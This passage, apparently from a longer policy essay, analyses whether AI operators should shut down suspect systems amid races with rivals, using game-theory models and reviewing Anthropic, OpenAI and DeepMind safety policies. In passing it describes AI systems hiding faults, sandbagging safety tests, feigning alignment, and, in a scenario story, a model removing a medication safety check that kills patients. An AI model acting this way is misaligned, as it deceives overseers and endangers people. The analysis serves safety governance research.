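The same drift could distort an AI company's estimate of p. In the earlier example, a warning sign that appears in 60% of misaligned systems and 10% of sound ones raised p from 1% to 5.7%. Suppose the sign keeps appearing without a disaster, and staff start to treat it as a quirk that 30% of sound systems show. The sign would then raise p only to about 2%, which is below the break-even value. The estimate would be lower only because staff had counted each alarm as false when no disaster followed, although a misaligned system could set off many alarms before doing serious harm. Akerlof noticed that people committed to a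 course similarly filter out information that counts against it. His remedy was to limit the initial commitment and keep supplying contradictory information.

Challenger is weaker evidence that deferral is wrong. Researchers study it because it ended in disaster, but organisations tolerate many faults that never kill anyone. NASA could also have waited for warmer weather without exposing anyone to an enemy. The AI case is worse in another way, because a suspect system may try to hide its faults, whereas engineers could inspect the O-rings for damage after each flight.

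### Growing dependence

Each month of use also tends to make a later shutdown harder, because staff hand more work to the system, forget how to do it themselves, and let older tools fall out of date. OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 partly because of its own earlier decisions to rely on it. An operator who treats the difficulty of shutdown as a given each month will miss that deferring makes the system harder to shut down later.

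Suppose that after a year of growing reliance, a sound system lowers the chance of external harm by 4 percentage points instead of 2. That alone would raise the break-even probability from 4.8% to 9.1% and make the case for deferral look much stronger. But the larger reduction comes from giving the system more work and access, which also gives a misaligned system more ways to do harm. If h doubles as well, from 20% to 40%, the break-even probability returns to 4.8%.

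The vote is as close as before, but the operator is worse off than it was a year earlier. If the system is 5% likely to be misaligned, the expected loss on the 100-point scale has doubled for both options, from 1 to 2 for running the system another year and from 0.95 to 1.9 for shutting it down.

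## What happens when rivals reason the same way

The break-even rule treats the external threat as fixed. But a rival company or government may be seeing warning signs in its own system and making the same calculation. If each side keeps its suspect system running because the other does, each creates the threat that the other uses to justify the delay.

### Two operators with suspect systems

Suppose two operators, A and B, must each decide whether to shut down a suspect system without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better:

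| | B shuts down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A shuts down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will shut down. Shutting down is worth 4q to A, and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. A should therefore shut down if q is above 50%, and the same reasoning applies to B. If each expects the other to shut down, both do and get 4. If each expects the other to continue, both continue and get 1, and neither can do better by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

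If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, the operators face a prisoner's dilemma. Where q is the probability that the other operator shuts down, continuing is worth 1 + 4q and shutting down is worth 4q. Continuing is always worth more, so both operators continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by shutting down.

In the stag hunt, A needs a good reason to believe that B will stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, even proof that B had stopped would not persuade A to stop, so somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for continuing.

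Some AI leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Such statements are only weak evidence that they are in one, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by persuading the other side to stop and would say much the same thing.

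### Which game it is

What happens depends heavily on how dangerous the systems are. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows this with a two-player game. A player who builds a powerful AI loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If either player builds, there is some chance of doom, in which case both lose ten units.

Grace sets the chance of doom at 50%. If a player's rival holds back, building then yields −1 on average, so the player should hold back too. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10, so the player should build.

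The game changes with the chance of doom, D. Building alone yields 9 − 20D, which is positive when D is below 45%. Building against a rival who also builds yields −1 − 10D, which is greater than −10 when D is below 90%.

| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the rival does |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

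The 90% figure is based on the assumption that two AIs are no more dangerous than one. If each could cause the catastrophe independently, a second one would add risk, and the upper cutoff would fall to about 68%. Operators who say the danger exists anyway because of their rival are making the same assumption, and they should explain why their own system would not add to the danger.

The cutoffs also depend on Grace's invented payoffs. An operator would do better to calculate the break-even probability twice, once for a rival that continues and once for a rival that stops. Suppose running the system lowers the chance of external harm by 6 percentage points if the rival continues, but by only 1 point if the rival stops. With the other base figures unchanged, p* is 13% in the first case and 2.4% in the second. An operator who thinks its system is 5.7% likely to be misaligned, as in the example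 with one warning sign, should continue if the rival continues and stop if the rival stops.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposing view, that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that governments value relative capability over absolute safety because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment is a future one. Many governments may well think this way, but the argument is less convincing once an operator has caught its own system lying. Misalignment is then at least as immediate a danger as a rival that might catch up in six months.

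### *Racing to the Precipice*

The calculation gets harder when there are more than two rivals and degrees of caution between full operation and shutdown. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

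A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For an operator with a suspect system, s is roughly the chance that the system it relies on is sound. Going back to an older, better understood model raises s but lowers the operator's score.

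Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

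s = μ / (e·n)

with a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and the level of enmity between teams, e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses s = 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

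Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

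More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. Extra teams can lower it instead when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

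In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is narrowly ahead has a strong reason to cut safety, whereas a team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. The model therefore implies that published comparisons showing rivals a few points apart could be doing harm.

But the model makes some strong assumptions: the teams choose once, nobody can wait and learn, and the smallest advantage in score wins everything. When Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's general index, a few more points would not have given either company control of the world. The 90% figure applies to a much more decisive contest.

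### Close rivals and frustrated laggards

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the top score always wins. In their model of two states, luck also matters, but it matters less as m, which they call decisiveness, increases. If the states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m is 1, to 73% when m is 10, and to over 99% when m is 50.

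More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. If states know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the race is riskier than if they know only their own when decisiveness is high, but safer when it is low. In one example, the switch comes when decisiveness, m, is 6. States that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and need not compete so hard, or that they are close and have reason to compete harder. The calming effect is stronger when decisiveness is low.

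The researchers illustrate this with several historical cases. The United States gave its satellite programme higher priority only after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched the first American satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they are only a weak test of it.

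The model also covers races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. This fits suspect AI systems well, because a company in second place can run a misaligned system too. Each side then invests less in safety, since its own caution removes only part of the risk. Suppose winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own capability. The states then choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner mattered, unless the risk is low enough for them to be fully safe in both cases.

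*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that fully understands the technology can deploy it safely.

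In their model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high. A state that is far behind gives up, and a state that has drawn level has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners. The danger comes from a state that is behind but could win only by cutting corners. When enmity is moderate or the state that is behind is weak, the risk is lower while it is behind and rises if it catches up.

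*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some behavioural support. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in a game have much less at stake than a government, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

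*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how a safety improvement can backfire. In one low-enmity example, both states always deploy the powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, a state that is behind can wait, and above 20% the leader can wait as well. Lowering the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the total risk, because both states then deploy. The calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest stable pattern available to them.

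An operator could make a similar mistake with a suspect system. If engineers halve the chance that it causes a catastrophe and the operator then triples its access, the danger may well increase. Further improvements do reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough that nobody would hold it back.

### Knowing that the rival has stopped

Armstrong and colleagues worry about rivals knowing each other's capability. But an operator that would stop if its rival stopped needs to know about its rival's conduct, so that it can see whether the rival has stopped.

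In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises.

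| Risk of disaster from racing (per unit of time) | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing, or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace, but not racing without end |

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Above the lower cutoff, the extra profit from a joint race no longer makes up for the danger. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down also loses ground if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can achieve this alone, much as in the stag hunt. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to make it race.

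The firms in this model care only about profit. If they also cared about the people a disaster would kill, they would find it easier to hold back.

Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to hold back. If a firm keeps its newest model hidden in-house for some time before release, it can break an understanding with a rival and build a lead before the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, the understanding may collapse. This is a serious problem for shutdown decisions, since a company can withdraw a suspect system from the public and keep using it internally.

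*Racing to Ruin* adds the assumption that each firm thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster, even when both are in fact sensible. Two sensible firms will very probably stop if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

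Both models fit pausing development better than shutting down a system. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing keeps earning from the technology it already has, at no further risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a capability that is ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause, and a firm cannot withdraw it. Compared with a firm that pauses, an operator that shuts down a suspect system gives up more and may remove more danger, so the models' cutoffs would not apply directly to shutdown.

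### *The Manhattan Trap*

Some people have proposed that the United States race China to build superintelligence, through an effort like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons given for this race are also reasons against it.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well-informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions. First, a rational rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the datacentres before the project was finished. Second, a system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and the sudden jump in ability needed for a decisive advantage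 would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, even an obedient superintelligence would give a few people enough power to end American democracy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

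Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0, on the reading that fits their argument, though their table seems to print these two payoffs in the wrong order. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than 11% likely to do the same. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

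The 11% threshold depends entirely on the payoffs. The threshold is 50% in the first game above and 80% in Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom. Even if everyone agreed that the race was a stag hunt, they could still disagree about whether there was enough trust to stop.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state can fail to stop. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which it considers as bad as the disaster, so it builds. It would hold back if it could get its estimate for China below 10%.

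This example assumes that the United States wants only to survive and gains nothing from winning, which is the weakest point of the argument. If winning is worth v and the disaster is a loss of 1, then at a 10% chance of losing control, building is worth 0.9v − 0.1, which is positive when v is above about 0.11. A government that values winning at an eighth of what it would lose in the disaster would therefore build even if it were certain that China would not, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% chance of losing control, v would have to be above 1. The argument is therefore strong if control is likely to fail, and fairly weak if governments are confident in their methods and want to win.

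The two sides may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when one rival's AI is more likely to be misaligned than the other's. A state that believes its own AI is safer has an extra reason to develop advanced AI first, and both states can believe this at once.

Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest, at least for a shutdown. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous datacentres that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But by 2026, the companies with the most capable models were running them in the same kind of datacentres as their commercial products. Satellite images can show that a datacentre is operating, but not whether it is running the suspect system or its predecessor.

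*The Manhattan Trap* is useful to an operator deciding about a system it already has because it links the two dangers. If AI is powerful enough for a rival's lead to be catastrophic, a misaligned AI of similar power is probably catastrophic too. If d and h rise in proportion, p* stays the same, as it did with growing dependence. A greater threat from a rival therefore does not justify tolerating more suspicion of the operator's own system, unless that system is less dangerous than the rival's.

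### A one-month lead

The AI Futures Project's variant of *AI 2027* shows how closely matched companies might behave. OpenBrain begins 2027 only about a month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Each company believes it will lose to the others if it slows down.

In the spring, while updating software that dispenses medicine in hospitals, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check to make the program faster. It knows this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, but soon uses the suspect successor in-house anyway. OpenBrain devotes 3% to safety and does not slow down, despite rumours that its Agent-3 is only pretending to be aligned.

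NeuroMorph resembles the capable laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, since it is close enough to win but a long shutdown would end its chances. OpenBrain has hardly more room to pause, because a six-week halt would use up its lead. No company in the story permanently shuts down its best system on its own initiative, and it is the President who orders the shutdown of Agent-4.

Yet the close race makes that order easier to give, because America still has Elaris's model, Elara-3. The government lets Elara-3 keep running under strict controls while experts continue testing it. The government then moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the country narrowly regains its lead over China by December. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because its own model is nearly as good by then. Governments without a good alternative are more willing to run Agent-4 after it leaks.

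A one-month lead makes a company less willing to shut down its system but makes its government more willing, as long as a competitor's system is sound. That condition holds in the story because its author, who describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, made Elara-3 mostly aligned. If all three companies had trained their models in the same flawed way, the President would have had nothing to switch to.

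The author also gave little weight to competitive pressure when working out how the story would differ from *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain already spent only 3% on safety when it had no close American rival. A company that neglects safety when comfortably ahead will not necessarily become careful if its rivals slow down.

### Is slowing down realistic?

Grace thinks that people give up on slowing AI much too easily. She argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies over worries about safety or ethics, as they have with nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

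Holding back doesn't always require a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. Grace argues that if AI were likely enough to kill its makers, good information might do much to stop people from building it, and social disapproval and similar local laws might do more. Several countries with very different cultures have avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement.

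Grace also responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had suggested that a campaign for caution would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, letting reckless ones build advanced AI first. She replies that people wrongly assume they can influence only their own country. If only competition with China keeps the United States from slowing down, she argues, then China is in an excellent position to propose a joint slowdown, and someone could tell the Chinese so. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes feared that attempts at regulation would fail and turn AI researchers against the safety community. Grace answers that many of those researchers share the community's concern about AI. In surveys, the median researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%.

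Events have since supported part of her case. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, the heads of several leading American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to do so. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The idea was no longer taboo, though supporting a joint slowdown is much easier than being the first to stop.

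The historical examples are weaker support for a shutdown during a race. A country that bans cloning gives its enemies no military advantage, but the countries that feared losing a war did build nuclear weapons. Most of the examples also concern technologies that people declined to develop or adopt widely, whereas an operator with a suspect system has to switch off something that its staff and customers already use. Japan shut down working reactors after Fukushima, but no rival stood to gain from the closures.

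Grace argues that slowing down can be better even if the rival keeps racing. In one of her models, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely to use its victory badly. The careful side should still put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50% to zero. Half the value of its safety work also reaches the rival, and a fairly safe AI built by the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own.

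The result depends on the operator sharing its research with rivals, who may ignore it, distrust it or have no time to use it. A rival that has stolen the suspect system may not believe the warning about it. But an operator that has found a fault in its own system has evidence that its rivals probably need. If they trained their systems in a similar way, publishing that evidence could lower the external threat even as the shutdown raises it.

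## Company safety policies that depend on competitors' conduct

Some AI companies have safety rules that depend on what their rivals do. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic once promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay mainly when it is well ahead of its rivals or when they are careful too.

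### The old promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy dates from September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the central promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 2.2 also covered models already in use. If a model passed a danger threshold and Anthropic could not contain the risk even with temporary safeguards, it would withdraw the model and go back to one below the threshold. If it could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would delete them. This was close to a shutdown rule, but most of the thresholds concerned what a model could do, such as helping to make biological weapons, rather than signs that the model had aims of its own.

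Anthropic's policy addressed misalignment mainly through a threshold for AI research. Once a model could speed up that research enough, Anthropic had to identify the model's misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. It may be true both that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to constrain the company and that the rule needed replacing because nobody could apply it with confidence.

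The old promise had exceptions. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only if AI would be useful for defence and Anthropic consulted governments. A footnote in version 2.2 added that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

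Anthropic overstated the change in 2026 when it wrote that its previous policy had disregarded what other developers did. The previous policy had allowed for other developers' conduct as an exception in a footnote, and the new policy was organised around it.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem similar to the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

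Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' conduct from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI could carry out serious sabotage make a strong argument that the AI will not do so. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. Regardless of what competitors do, it plans to publish what it knows about its systems' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and how large it thinks the risk is.

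A November 2026 proposal by Amodei has the same structure. It would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the period Amodei wants for all companies.

The collective-action argument is stronger for a long halt than for a short one. A company that stopped developing AI for two years would probably lose its influence and much of its ability to study the best models. A company that switched off one suspect system for two months would still have its staff, computers and older models. It could also study the suspect system offline, which is fairly valuable safety research. The argument would apply to the shorter halt only if leads compound so quickly that two months would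 leave the company unable to catch up.

### A suspect system under the new policy

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main promises about competitors apply only to models Anthropic defines as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also qualifies if AI progress is twice as fast as both the speed Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For this second test, the speedup must probably be due in large part to AI doing the research, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

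Suppose Anthropic discovers that a highly capable model has been doing badly on safety tests on purpose. What Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires next depends on the company's rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
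| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| None of these | No promise to delay |

If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would have to hold the model back, because it could hardly make a strong safety argument about a model it had just caught cheating. But the lead would shrink during the delay, and the obligation lasts only while the lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, makes no progress during the delay, and stops regarding its lead as significant when two months are left. The obligation then ends after four months. If the safety work needs eight months, Anthropic would be free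 to resume with the work half done and the model still under suspicion.

Someone who favours deferral could defend this arrangement as a sensible use of a lead, since the company is as cautious as it can be without falling behind. Its weakness is that the duty ends when Anthropic *believes* it has lost its significant lead, and the policy has no number for "significant". Published estimates of America's lead over China vary widely, so a company that wanted to resume could choose a low one.

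Anthropic would have to match its relevant rivals if all of them were safe. This promise is the most useful one for dealing with a suspect system, because Anthropic would lose its reason for running a doubtful model if a rival could show that its own was sound. It also gives rivals reason to expect that they will not be alone in being cautious, which matters in a stag hunt, where cooperating pays off only if others cooperate too.

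Neither situation seems likely to hold for long. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. "Clear evidence" that nobody else will soon catch up would therefore be hard to find. Strong evidence that every rival is safe would be even harder to find, since few of the top Chinese companies had published any safety results as of 2025.

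Anthropic would therefore usually have to decide for itself what to do with the suspect system. It would also make that decision itself if the system were not "highly capable", however suspicious its behaviour. This exception for less capable systems may not matter for much longer. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside group found in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. If this measures the kind of progress that Anthropic's definition refers to, the company may already have a highly capable model or be close to having one.

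The word "delay" is also a difficulty, because delaying deployment clearly means holding back a launch but less clearly means withdrawing a system that staff and customers already use. Version 2.2 was more explicit about this.

### The freedom to pause anyway

The new policy does not stop Anthropic from being more careful than it has promised. After readers asked about this, the company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises do not cover.

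Anthropic used this freedom when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei announced the delay in November 2026 and said that no incident had prompted it. He also said that Anthropic had limited staff use of another frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported.

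The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have objected to the delay. However, the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and other news was moving the price. A six-week training delay is also much less demanding than a shutdown, because every existing model keeps running. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have had a gap in training anyway.

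Permission to pause is weaker than a duty to pause in one important respect. An employee who thinks a suspect system should go offline can cite a duty, as can a director or a journalist. If the policy only permits a pause, the employee has to make the whole case for one to colleagues who can point to a rival two months behind.

### How marginal risk analysis works

When neither a clear lead nor careful rivals oblige Anthropic to delay, it can justify going ahead by marginal risk, the risk that one developer's systems add to the risk from everyone else's. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

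Anthropic must disclose more if it relies even partly on this argument at a time when AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry. Its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, then has to cover four additional subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how much the comparison influenced its assessment;
- what good comes from keeping its models or building better ones;
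- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

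These checks are useful, particularly the Trust's approval, since its members should care less than executives about losing customers. But the policy has no test for when a role is "major", and no level of risk at which the Board or the Trust must refuse. The reports are also too infrequent for a suspect system, because a company that reconsiders a shutdown monthly could postpone it several times between them. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an in-house model is significantly riskier than any it has analysed publicly, but the policy does not require the Board and the Trust to approve that analysis.

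Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk. Reporting both matters because a company that gave only the marginal figure could make a dangerous industry look safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of including both but criticises the Trust for not using its power to ask for an outside review.

### When every addition is small

Suppose five companies each run a suspect system with an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one company shuts its system down, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its system adds less than two percentage points to a total risk of nearly 10%.

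A company that can change only its own conduct should still use the individual figure, as the break-even rule does. But it has to compare that added risk with the protection its system adds, not with the total risk. In the base example, running the system lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 1 percentage point through the protection it provides. A company whose system adds 1.8 points of risk should therefore shut it down, even though the company is responsible for only a fifth of the danger.

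Comparing the risk a company adds with the total risk also makes other companies' recklessness seem to excuse its own risk. If the other four systems each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 60%, and the careful company's 2% system adds only 0.8 percentage points. But the protection that system provides is also worth less then, unless it protects people from those four systems.

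The marginal argument can be far more misleading when applied to misuse. Suppose five companies sell models that would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and that this creates a 10% risk of catastrophe. The terrorist needs only one model, so if one company withdraws, the terrorist uses another and the risk stays at 10%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds no risk, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew.

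The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

So the marginal argument is most persuasive for dangers that any of several models could cause, such as help with weapons. It is much weaker for the operator of a suspect system, because a rival's misaligned AI doesn't make the operator's own any safer. In the example of five systems that each carry a 2% risk, the marginal risk of 1.8 percentage points is nearly as large as the absolute risk of 2 points. To defend keeping the system on, the operator needs evidence that it protects people from something, not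 just that other systems are dangerous too.

The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition also rests on the unstated assumption that nothing Anthropic does affects other companies' risks. Those companies can avoid the risks they create, but they may in turn be treating the risks from Anthropic's systems as unavoidable. If Anthropic's decision to stop would lead one of the other four companies in the example to stop too, it would remove about 3.7 points of risk instead of 1.8. To make the required disclosures about lobbying and competitors, the company must at least consider this possibility.

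### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and in the EU

Other developers have written competitor clauses too. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a system first. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical review of the main companies' safety rules, highlights this clause.

Under that version, OpenAI can relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

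OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. It applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic can take account of what rivals will soon do. It also requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's standard. If every company followed that rule, their standards could all fall towards the least careful developer's without quite reaching it. However, the test of overall risk is the same as marginal risk analysis, and each of the five companies in the terrorist example could pass it.

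The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a much looser reservation. In it, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. This gives rivals little idea of what Google DeepMind would do in any particular case.

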